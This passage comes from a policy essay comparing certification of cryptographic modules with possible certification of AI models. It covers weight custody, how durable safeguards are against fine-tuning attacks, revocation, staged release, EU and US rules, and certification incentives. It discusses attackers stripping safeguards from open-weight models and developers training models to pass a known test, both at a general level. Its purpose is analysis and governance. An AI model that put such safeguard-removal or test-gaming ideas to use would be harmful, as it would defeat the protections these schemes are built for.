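Developers have reasonable grounds for limiting access. Anthropic points out that some safety-relevant information would help malicious actors, and that details of computing and training are commercially sensitive. The Frontier Model Forum wants assessors to receive only the information they need, and only after showing they can protect it. It adds that outside assessments take time and computing power, that assessors' methods vary in quality, and that some tests may need only a representative version of the model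 and existing documents. These points are stronger for weights than for documents, since a leaked model cannot be recalled and could do more harm than an embarrassing memo.

Testers reply that limited access has already led them to examine the wrong things. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught some recent incidents, because the problems arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, which a tester cannot see by querying a model. But access alone does not solve this, and Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if the evaluators have too few resources or if companies ignore their findings when making decisions.

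The access a laboratory needs for certification depends on the claim. To test durability, it needs the weights, suitable data and enough computing power, but it can do most of the work outside the developer's offices. The Forum's minimum would therefore often be enough, provided it includes the weights. A laboratory cannot assess custody from outside, so for that claim it needs something much closer to the access that Apollo Research is asking for.

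## What happens when a certified model changes or the certificate proves wrong?

A laboratory tests a product as it is on the day of the test, so a CMVP certificate covers only the exact version of the module tested. If the manufacturer changes even one line of code, the new version needs its own approval. This rule is sensible because one careless line can undo a module's protection, but it also applies to changes that repair flaws.

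### When the repaired version has no certificate

Suppose someone publishes a serious flaw in the certified firmware of the tax office's signing card, and the manufacturer has a repaired version ready within a week. The tax office must then choose between certified firmware that attackers now know how to exploit and repaired firmware that nobody has certified. A US federal agency would face contradictory duties, because it must both patch known flaws and use certified modules.

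The conflict arises most often in cloud services, whose operators change their software constantly. FedRAMP is the US programme that approves such services for federal agencies. Its *Strengthening the use of cryptography to secure federal cloud systems* (2024) points out that some of the most notorious security flaws, such as Heartbleed, were in cryptographic software, and that providers may need to patch faster than anyone can retest.

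In January 2025, FedRAMP (2025) stated a general preference for a patched module without a certificate over a certified one with a known flaw. A provider may use the latest fixes to a certified module (its "update stream") whether or not CMVP has approved them, but must show that major new versions went to CMVP within six months of release. If the provider has already blocked the flaw by other means, however, the old version may be safer, because new code can contain mistakes that testing would have caught.

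FedRAMP argues that many updates don't change the tested cryptographic functions, so much of the original assurance carries over. Its *Cryptographic Module Use* (2026) keeps this approach, and even the strictest form of the rule accepts update streams. A note added in October 2026 excludes algorithms that first appear in an update, because no laboratory has checked them.

Under NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Management Manual* (2025), CMVP puts modules with moderate security changes in the same queue as new ones, but smaller changes, such as fixing a published vulnerability, go into separate queues that should move faster.

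### The queue for certificates

A typical Level 1 certification took about a year in late 2025, of which testing took only two to four months, according to Lawlor's (2025) talk for the testing laboratory Lightship Security, *Navigating the FIPS 140-3 Process*. Lawlor estimated that the whole CMVP had about 15 people.

The module for the Go programming language illustrates the delay. Its first version received a certificate in spring 2026. Programmers had been able to use the next version since February, but it had only just joined CMVP's list, according to Geomys' *Go and FIPS 140 May update* (2026).

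Janovsky and colleagues' project saves daily copies of CMVP's list, and sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* for the Go module gives the dates for both versions. The table compares these dates with those of two other modules, but leaves out the time each module spent in the laboratory before joining the list.

| Module | Joined the list | Days until review began | Days on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go, first version | 20 May 2025 | 200 | 344 |
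| Amazon Nitro security engine | 24 May 2025 | 329 | 377 |
| Intel FNIC module | 7 June 2025 | 250 | 341 |
| Go, next version | 22 April 2026 | 87 | at least 205 |

The Amazon module waited almost eleven months for its review. The review then took 48 days, including comments, according to sec-certs' dates. Laboratories can also cause some of the delay. The Intel module's record at sec-certs includes 40 days in which CMVP was waiting for the laboratory to answer its comments.

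In July 2026, FedRAMP counted 285 modules in review and 234 in laboratory testing. (It gives the total as 521, but these add up to 519.) The review queue has since shrunk. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2026) shows 244 modules on 24 July, and sec-certs' *FIPS 140 Modules In Process* shows 196 on 22 August. By 30 November, NIST listed 181. Only 13 of the modules NIST named were still waiting for a review to begin, and nine of those had been waiting five weeks or less.

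The initial wait has therefore mostly gone, but the review can still be slow. SafeLogic submitted a module on 19 May 2026 and expected a certificate before the end of the year (Archer, 2026, *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP*). On 30 November the module was still in a round of comments. More modules will need review. NIST's *IUT list* had 226 in laboratories on 28 November, although manufacturers join that list voluntarily and NIST describes it as a marketing service.

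Some of the improvement may come from checking less. Lawlor reported in October 2025 that CMVP planned narrower reviews for some modules, such as Level 1 software, to clear the queue by mid-2026. Nobody has published evidence on whether the narrower reviews miss more flaws.

### The end of FIPS 140-2

On 21 September 2026, the remaining certificates under the previous standard, FIPS 140-2, moved to a historical list. Agencies may keep using modules on that list in existing systems but may not add them to new ones. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort* shows that CMVP began accepting modules under the new standard in September 2020. Many cloud providers were still waiting for a replacement when the old certificates moved.

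FedRAMP gave providers three options. A provider could switch to a different module that already had a FIPS 140-3 certificate, stay on the old module until its replacement passed, or install the replacement before it passed. FedRAMP said it "cannot and will not help" providers choose. A provider that took either of the last two options had to record an open vulnerability.

The old modules were no easier to break on 22 September than the day before. A provider might therefore have had to report a vulnerability in a module with no known flaw. Expiry dates push manufacturers to meet newer requirements, but they work badly if the authority can't approve replacements in time.

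### Automating the review

NIST's main remedy is automation. *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (Celi, Calis and colleagues, 2026), a draft guide, acknowledges that certification has recently taken up to two years, while new versions of cryptographic software appear every few weeks or months. NIST worked with companies and laboratories to build a system that identifies which requirements apply to a module, accepts the laboratory's evidence in a standard format, and immediately flags anything missing. Previously, a laboratory might not have learned of a gap until a reviewer reached its report months later.

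The project began with software, and extending it to hardware at all four levels needed little extra work. NIST was adding the system to CMVP's operations during 2026. But Celi and colleagues report no measured time savings, and they still want a human to check that a submission makes sense. The system also handles only first-time submissions so far. They leave for later the submissions that only repair a known vulnerability, where speed matters most.

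### AI models change faster

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and had published the weights of GLM-5.3 by early September. At that pace, if a model's certificate took 344 days, as the first Go module's did, three or four newer releases would be out before it arrived. A developer that held back the weights until then would lose much of the model's commercial value. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, would have been 408 days behind the closed models on Raschka's index instead of 64.

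An AI scheme wouldn't have to have a queue like CMVP's. The hypothetical certificate in the discussion of testing involved 30 days of specialist work, so a well-staffed authority might finish in a couple of months. That would still be a long wait for developers who release a new model every quarter.

Assurance would also be hard to carry over from one version to the next. An engineer can compare two versions of a cryptographic module and see that the encryption code is unchanged. But further training can alter every weight in an AI model, and nobody can identify the part that holds the safeguard and confirm that it is intact. An update stream for AI models would therefore need new tests for each version.

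A program could rerun the standard attacks without the specialists, but the computing could still cost up to $3.6 million per version, since the hypothetical certificate allowed 360 attempts at up to $10,000 each. A laboratory could run the full set only on major releases and a small sample on minor ones, though the sample might miss a new weakness.

### ROCA: replacing the keys of a country

Estonia's experience in 2017 shows how a government can recover when a certified product fails. Estonians use their state identity cards to log in to public services, sign contracts and vote online. The chip in each card holds a secret key. A digital certificate, which is different from a product certificate, confirms that the matching public key belongs to the cardholder.

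Early that year, researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic found a flaw, which they later named ROCA, in a code library on Infineon chips. The library generated keys for RSA, a widely used method of encryption and signing. An RSA public key is the product of two large secret prime numbers, and it is secure only if nobody can work out those primes. To save time, the library chose primes with a particular structure. This left a pattern in the public key, so an attacker could recognise an affected key and then find the primes far faster than normal. The researchers estimated that breaking a key as long as those on the Estonian cards would cost $20,000 to $40,000. Chips with this library had passed evaluations under both FIPS 140-2 and Common Criteria.

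The researchers told Infineon in February and kept the details secret until the autumn. At the end of August, Estonia, a country of 1.3 million people, learned that about 750,000 of its cards were affected. It told the public on 5 September. It closed the public directory of keys to make it harder for attackers to collect targets, but left the cards working. Local elections in October went ahead with online voting.

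In late October, cardholders began replacing their keys, either online or at a government office. On 3 November, with the flaw now public, Estonia suspended the digital certificates of affected cards that their holders had not updated. These cards stopped working online but remained valid as physical identification. The update service struggled with demand, so the authorities gave priority to people such as doctors who needed their cards for work. Everyone else had until the end of March 2018 to update. Officials knew of no case in which anyone had misused the flaw.

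Several things made this recovery possible. The chips also supported elliptic-curve cryptography, which did not have the flaw, so most people could keep their cards. The cards accepted new software, unlike the YubiKeys affected by EUCLEAK. The researchers' silence gave Infineon and Estonia time to prepare. Most importantly, online services checked whether a card's digital certificate was still valid. Once Estonia suspended the certificate, a thief who had worked out the card's secret key could no longer log in as the cardholder.

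Even after suspension, anyone who had already obtained a file encrypted for an affected card could work out the old key and read the file.

### Closed models can be replaced, downloaded ones can't

A developer that serves a closed model from its own computers can respond even faster than Estonia did. It can install a repaired model for all its customers at once, add a filter while it works on the repair, or go back to an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. An authority that revoked the certificate could require one of these steps before restoring it.

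This applies only while the developer has the only copies. If someone steals the weights, the developer can fix the security flaw and protect its next model, but it can no longer control the stolen one. Revoking a custody certificate then mainly warns customers about the company.

The developer of an open-weight model can publish a better version, but nobody has to install it, and people who want to exploit a broken safeguard have the least reason to. A developer can't suspend a downloaded model the way an issuer can suspend a digital certificate. A stolen identity key only works for logging in while banks and ministries accept it, but a downloaded model works for anyone with a suitable computer.

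Secrecy before publication is also less useful for open-weight models. The ROCA researchers' delay ended with a repair. If researchers find a cheap way to remove an open-weight model's safeguards, secrecy can only postpone misuse, because the developer can't repair copies already downloaded. If an authority revoked the certificate, it would warn honest users but also reveal to attackers that a method exists.

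### Versions the laboratory never saw

Most people run modified versions of an open-weight model, which the certificate doesn't cover. Some compress the model by storing each weight less precisely, so that it fits on cheaper hardware. Others fine-tune it or merge it with another model, for instance by averaging the two sets of weights.

Compression is the easiest change to deal with because there are only a few popular methods. A laboratory could apply them itself, test the compressed models and list their hashes on the certificate. It can't do the same for fine-tuned or merged models, because there is no limit to the number people can make. At most, it could estimate how often typical harmless fine-tuning damages the safeguards. A company that fine-tunes a certified model would still have to test its own version or do without a certificate.

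### What revocation could still achieve

Revocation would work best on organisations that want to follow the rules. Governments could require their offices to stop using a revoked model, as US agencies must with a revoked module. A milder alternative, modelled on the historical list, would let a hospital keep using a model in an existing system while it looked for a replacement, but not build anything new on it. This would make sense if the failed safeguard mattered only when someone deliberately attacked the model, which the hospital has no wish to do.

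Websites that distribute weights could take down the revoked file, and cloud companies could refuse to run it. They could find exact copies by their hashes, but they would need another way to recognise altered ones. Removing the main download page would make the model harder for casual users to find, but determined users would get it from someone who already had it.

Revocation could also affect who pays for harm, depending on the country's law. A company that kept offering a revoked model to the public would find it harder to argue that it had taken reasonable care. This gives businesses a reason to switch models, but it has little effect on anonymous users or people who intend to commit a serious crime.

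None of this removes the model from an attacker's computer. The danger falls only as society's defences improve, or as better models become freely available and the old one gives an attacker no extra advantage, which is hardly a success for the certificate.

### Releasing a model in stages

Publishing weights is irreversible, but a developer can delay it. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes between February and November 2019, starting with the smallest, so that it could watch for misuse before publishing the largest. A developer could first offer a model only through its own service, then give the weights to a laboratory and selected researchers, and publish them last. If someone found a serious weakness before publication, the developer could still fix it or cancel the release.

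The early stages would reveal less about tamper resistance than about other risks. Customers of an online service can't fine-tune the weights unless the developer lets them, so months without incident would be little evidence of what would happen after publication. Tests by the selected researchers would be more informative, but each additional copy of the weights could leak. In 2023, the weights of Meta's LLaMA model appeared on a public file-sharing network about a week after Meta began giving them to approved researchers.

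Delay has a commercial cost too, especially when rivals publish similar models without waiting. It also keeps the model from people with legitimate uses for it, including researchers who study how to make safeguards last.

### Certificates that expire quickly

An authority could also issue short-term certificates and test each model against newer attacks before renewal. Unlike revocation, expiry happens by default, so an authority reluctant to admit a mistake would have to renew a doubtful certificate to keep it in place.

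CMVP's two-year interim certificates, introduced to shorten its validation queue, are a partial precedent. atsec's *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation* explains that they carried less assurance because CMVP reviewed the modules less rigorously. atsec described the queue as much improved, but Lawlor found that the certificates had not significantly shortened waiting times.

For AI models, frequent renewal would multiply the work. If certificates lasted six months and the authority kept each model certified for two years, every model would need four tests, and the scheme would need about 30 full-time specialists instead of the eight estimated earlier. Developers might prefer to spend their money on certifying a new model rather than renewing an old one. Certificates would then lapse on models with no known problems, and users might learn to ignore the expiry date.

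## What would make developers seek certification?

Certification costs money, delays releases and may fail, so a developer needs a good reason to apply. Makers of cryptographic modules have one, because US federal agencies are not allowed to use an uncertified module to protect their data.

### How buying rules create demand

Before FIPS 140 existed, the American government required Orange Book certification for computers that handled classified information at more than one level of secrecy. Anderson and Fuloria credit this rule with creating a market for evaluated systems.

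Such a rule also affects companies that never sell to the government. FedRAMP applies the FIPS rule to cloud providers, so they need certified modules from their own suppliers. Other organisations adopt the standard to avoid writing their own. The draft SL5 standard, for instance, would have AI developers buy encryption devices certified to FIPS 140-3 Level 3, although no government agency is the customer.

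Large private buyers can also press their suppliers to seek certification. The oil company Shell agreed to push for one security firm's certification in its contracts with suppliers of industrial control systems. Insurers have a reason to want certification too, because they pay for failures. Underwriters' Laboratories, founded in 1894, began by testing products such as fire doors for insurers. If insurers covered AI companies against claims for harm, they might ask for a certificate.

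For closed models, the US government could encourage certification by building on its existing approval process for cloud services. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a study for RAND by Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), notes that US agencies can use models from OpenAI and Anthropic through government-approved cloud services. The approval doesn't require the developers to apply the full set of security controls to the internal systems where they build the models, so a thief could steal the weights from a developer without breaching anything the government had approved. An agency could close this gap by buying only from developers with a custody certificate.

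Government purchasing is a weaker incentive for certifying the durability of safeguards. A tax office that buys a certified signing card protects its own keys, but an agency that runs an open-weight model gains little if strangers can't remove the safeguards from their own copies, so it would be demanding the certificate for the public's benefit. Refusing to buy also puts little pressure on a developer that gives its weights away, unless the developer earns money from government customers by other means, such as running the model for them.

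### RAND's four approaches

Mitch and colleagues studied seven American security schemes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and interviewed experts. They then compared four ways to improve security at AI developers. They focused mainly on theft and sabotage, so the comparison is more relevant to custody than to durability. The ratings are their own judgements, mostly of schemes that don't exist yet.

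| Approach | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by government | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification led by industry | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

**Government-enforced standards** would need a new law, under which an agency could inspect developers, fine them and suspend their operations. The law would cover every developer of high-risk models, so the agency could set strict requirements without driving participants away. In the RAND example, developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations would have to defend against hostile states and undergo break-in tests by government hackers. Developers of models trained with fewer than 10²³ would register their models, meet basic standards and certify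 themselves.

Computing power is easy to measure, but a fixed threshold would miss a growing number of dangerous models as developers learn to train them with less computing power. The high security rating also assumes that the required controls work, but the experts in RAND's earlier study disagreed about whether the controls for the top levels do.

**Authorisation for federal use** would extend FedRAMP to AI developers, with stricter requirements for more sensitive uses. A developer could avoid it by giving up federal customers, which limits how strict the requirements can be. Some smaller firms already stay out of American defence work because compliance costs too much.

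**Industry-led certification** would have a consortium set the standards and outside auditors check that developers meet them. Developers might take the rules more seriously if they had helped to write them, and they know which measures are practical. But the main penalty would be a damaged reputation, and a consortium may hesitate to publicise a member's failure. Mitch and colleagues found that industry-led schemes in electricity and card payments still depended on powers that government had authorised.

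Rules written by manufacturers can also leave out inconvenient attacks. American standards for high-security locks tested resistance to picking but not to bumping, another known technique. Anderson and Fuloria write that the makers had in effect written a test for threats they could handle fairly easily. An AI consortium could similarly choose only attacks that its members' safeguards survive.

**Self-regulation** would let each developer choose its own measures. Government would offer intelligence, advice and break-in testing to those that wanted them. Unchecked promises have a poor record. The US Department of Defense once let contractors vouch for their own compliance with its cybersecurity rules. In 2019, audits of a sample of contractors found that some lacked basic protections such as multifactor login. Many contractors now need an independent assessment.

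There are only a few leading AI developers, so they would be easier to supervise closely than the thousands of companies under some existing schemes. This is an advantage for any of the four approaches, but the small number also means that each developer's refusal to join a voluntary scheme would do more damage.

### What European law requires

On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained powers to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), it can request information, obtain access to a model and order a recall. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

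Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, whose safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models (text at artificialintelligenceact.eu). Companies that sign the code promise safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as fine-tuning attacks, and must take into account how they release the model.

For an open-weight model, this is close to a durability requirement, but the code doesn't set a standard attacker, budget or passing mark. Each developer decides what level of risk is acceptable and justifies its decision to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Independent evaluators must normally test the model as well. However, a developer may proceed without them if it searches early and finds none who are qualified. This could happen often because there are so few qualified evaluators.

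The code is more specific about how developers must guard the weights. They must keep a register of every stored copy and encrypt the copies as appropriate, with the keys on a trusted platform module. They must also limit how fast data can leave through software with access to the weights, or achieve the same protection another way. Each developer names the attackers it intends to withstand. The code doesn't require the trusted platform module to be certified, and it calls for outside security reviews only if a company's own expertise is inadequate.

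These security duties end when the developer publishes the weights. They also don't apply to a closed model that is less capable than some open-weight model, presumably because a thief could download the better one. As open-weight models improve, this exemption will cover more closed models.

The exemption is hard to apply when one model is better than another at some tasks and worse at others. Moonshot deliberately limited Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability, so a closed model could be less capable than Kimi overall but better at hacking. The code doesn't specify which comparison counts. If it's overall ability, a developer could skip the required protection for a model whose hacking ability makes it more dangerous than Kimi.

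Under European law, each developer gives the AI Office its own argument that its model is acceptably safe, and no laboratory certifies the result. A certificate could be useful evidence for that argument, so developers have some reason to seek one even though the law doesn't require it.

### The American testing framework

American developers had already agreed to some government testing. In May 2026, *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reported that Google, Microsoft and xAI would give government testers versions of their models with few or no safeguards, as Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to do in 2024.

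In June, President Trump ordered a voluntary framework for testing advanced models before release, and officials showed it to companies on 4 August. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. The government gets 30 days to review a model, during which the company must keep it in a high-security environment, limit which employees can use it and log their access. This resembles a small, temporary custody requirement.

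The framework excludes open-weight models, an exemption also reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). But on 13 August, *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (PYMNTS, 2026) relayed a *WIRED* report that the White House was preparing to include open models once they reached the frontier. The framework was still secret on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026), so outsiders could not check whether officials had made the change.

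Companies have an informal reason to take part in the White House's AI review. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reported that some industry representatives consider it risky to release a model without it. This pressure affects companies that want the government's goodwill, but a hospital choosing a model can't use the results, because it can't read the requirements and the government's tests of hacking ability are classified. With FIPS 140, by contrast, anyone can look up a module and see which level it passed.

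Anthropic has circulated a draft bill in Congress that would go further than the voluntary framework. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that evaluators would not need a licence, and that the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Without licensing, more organisations could offer tests, which would ease the shortage of testers. But a developer could choose a lenient evaluator, as in cryptographic certification, and the authority could not respond by withdrawing the evaluator's licence.

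### Would a durability requirement ban open models?

In July 2026, the release of Kimi K3 prompted a public dispute over whether Washington should restrict open-weight models. Lichtenberg (2026) counted 25 companies, including Nvidia and Microsoft, behind a 24 July tally of an open letter opposing restrictions. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) put the number at 235 by 2 August, with OpenAI among the later signatories.

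The letter argues that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". If a few companies control the most advanced models, one company's failure affects many users. Open weights let many researchers examine a model and develop safeguards for it. No published safeguard has withstood a well-funded attacker, so developers of highly capable open-weight models would fail a strict durability requirement however hard they tried. The requirement would in effect ban those models and remove the benefits of their openness.

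The case against exempting open-weight models starts from the same weakness, because an exemption would leave out the models for which safeguards inside the weights matter most. Amodei, writing for Anthropic, opposes banning open weights as a category but wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Less capable models, such as those from universities and start-ups, would be exempt. He argues that the tests should establish whether open models carry extra risk and whether developers can reduce it.

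Both sides have commercial interests. Anthropic sells closed models, while Nvidia sells chips and Microsoft rents out computers to people who run their own models. These interests are a reason to check both sides' evidence carefully, but they don't show which side is right.

Much depends on whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei doubts that it does in biology, where an attacker might make a pandemic virus quickly while society would take years to produce and distribute a defence. Defenders could fare better in computer security, because they can sometimes repair a flaw within days of finding it. A single rule for all open-weight models would ignore this difference.

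The choice of requirement matters just as much. If developers had to prove that nobody could remove their safeguards, even a fairly harmless model would fail. Requiring them to show instead that a tampered model stays below a fixed danger level would ban only the most capable releases, and would ban them because of the danger they pose.

A government could also require developers to have their models tested and publish the results, without setting a passing mark. NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, has similarly recommended that the government encourage and standardise audits of powerful models, including open-weight ones, and compel them if appropriate. Requiring only testing and disclosure would let open releases continue and give buyers better information. It would not stop a developer from publishing a model that tested badly, and the published result might help attackers choose that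 model.

### Developers the scheme can't reach

An American or European authority can't prevent a developer abroad from publishing weights online. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and their developers have less reason to seek the US government's favour. A lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said the voluntary framework was never the right tool for Kimi K3 or Alibaba's Qwen. Others warned that lighter treatment of open models could give Chinese companies an advantage.

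Governments have more power over the companies that use or host these models. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees recommended barring Chinese open-weight models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). Such a rule could keep the government from depending on a model it distrusts. It would do little about misuse because the people likely to misuse a model are seldom legitimate American businesses, as Amodei says of a wider ban on business use.

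A ban based on nationality would also remove a reason for Chinese developers to seek a certificate, since even the best result would not get them the contract. A rule that admitted any model with an acceptable certificate would preserve that incentive. But it would work only if the government trusted the test to find hidden weaknesses as well as removable safeguards, which is much harder than finding removable safeguards alone.

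Governments could also make hosts responsible for the security of the models they run. Axios reports that in 2025 the Trump administration considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. A cloud company under such a rule would have good reason to pay for tests itself.

A host, insurer or government could commission a durability test of an open-weight model without the developer's cooperation, because anyone can download the model and give it to a laboratory. The laboratory would not know what the developer had left out of the training data, and the test would come after release. Even so, buyers could use the results to compare models whose developers had never applied for a certificate.

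This approach can't cover a closed foreign model, because checking custody requires the developer's cooperation. It also doesn't prevent the first publication of a dangerous model. Amodei therefore argues that effective testing would have to be global and include China. He thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons may be possible because it is in China's interest too.

### When a label is worth having

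Certification is also meant to help buyers who can't judge quality themselves, a problem Anderson and Fuloria explain with an example from the economist George Akerlof. Suppose a town has 100 used cars for sale, 50 reliable ones worth $2,000 each and 50 bad ones worth $1,000 each. Buyers who can't tell them apart might offer the average, $1,500. Owners of reliable cars then refuse to sell, so most of the remaining cars are bad and the price falls towards $1,000. A developer that spends heavily on durable safeguards faces a similar problem if buyers can't distinguish them from cheap ones.

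A label helps only if a good product can earn it more cheaply than a bad one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI certificate would bring a developer $5 million in extra profit before certification costs. A developer with strong safeguards can pass for $1 million in testing costs, so it applies. A developer with weak safeguards would first have to spend $8 million on improvements, so it doesn't. But if the second developer can pass for $2 million by training its model for the known test, it will apply too, and buyers can no longer tell the two apart. Secret test questions and attacks chosen by specialists make this shortcut more expensive.

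A label that is too easy to get may attract the wrong applicants. In 2006, Ben Edelman studied websites with a seal from TRUSTe, an industry scheme meant to identify trustworthy sites, and found that they were more than twice as likely to be malicious as randomly chosen sites. Some dishonest operators evidently found it cheaper to buy the seal than to stop misbehaving, while well-known honest sites may not have needed it.

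Certificates can also shift blame. British banks cited the security of chip-and-PIN cards when they refused to refund customers, which weakened their own reason to prevent fraud. Card fraud rose by half in the three years after the system was introduced. Anderson and Fuloria blame the shift in liability, though other changes, such as the growth of online shopping, may also have contributed. If a certificate protected an AI developer from all claims, the developer would have less reason to act when someone found a new way to remove the safeguards.

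Conversely, a scheme can end up with no customers if certification increases their liability. EU rules presumed that a signature made with a certified electronic device was valid. The device's owner could therefore be liable for signatures that someone else had made with it, so few people wanted one. AI developers would similarly avoid a certificate that exposed them to more lawsuits.

A court could instead treat the certificate as evidence that the developer had taken reasonable care, but only for the specific claim the laboratory had tested. A custody certificate would then not be a defence for a company that let customers remove its model's safeguards by fine-tuning. The protection could also end if the developer learned of a serious weakness and failed to take the steps still available to it, such as warning users or withdrawing its hosted copies.
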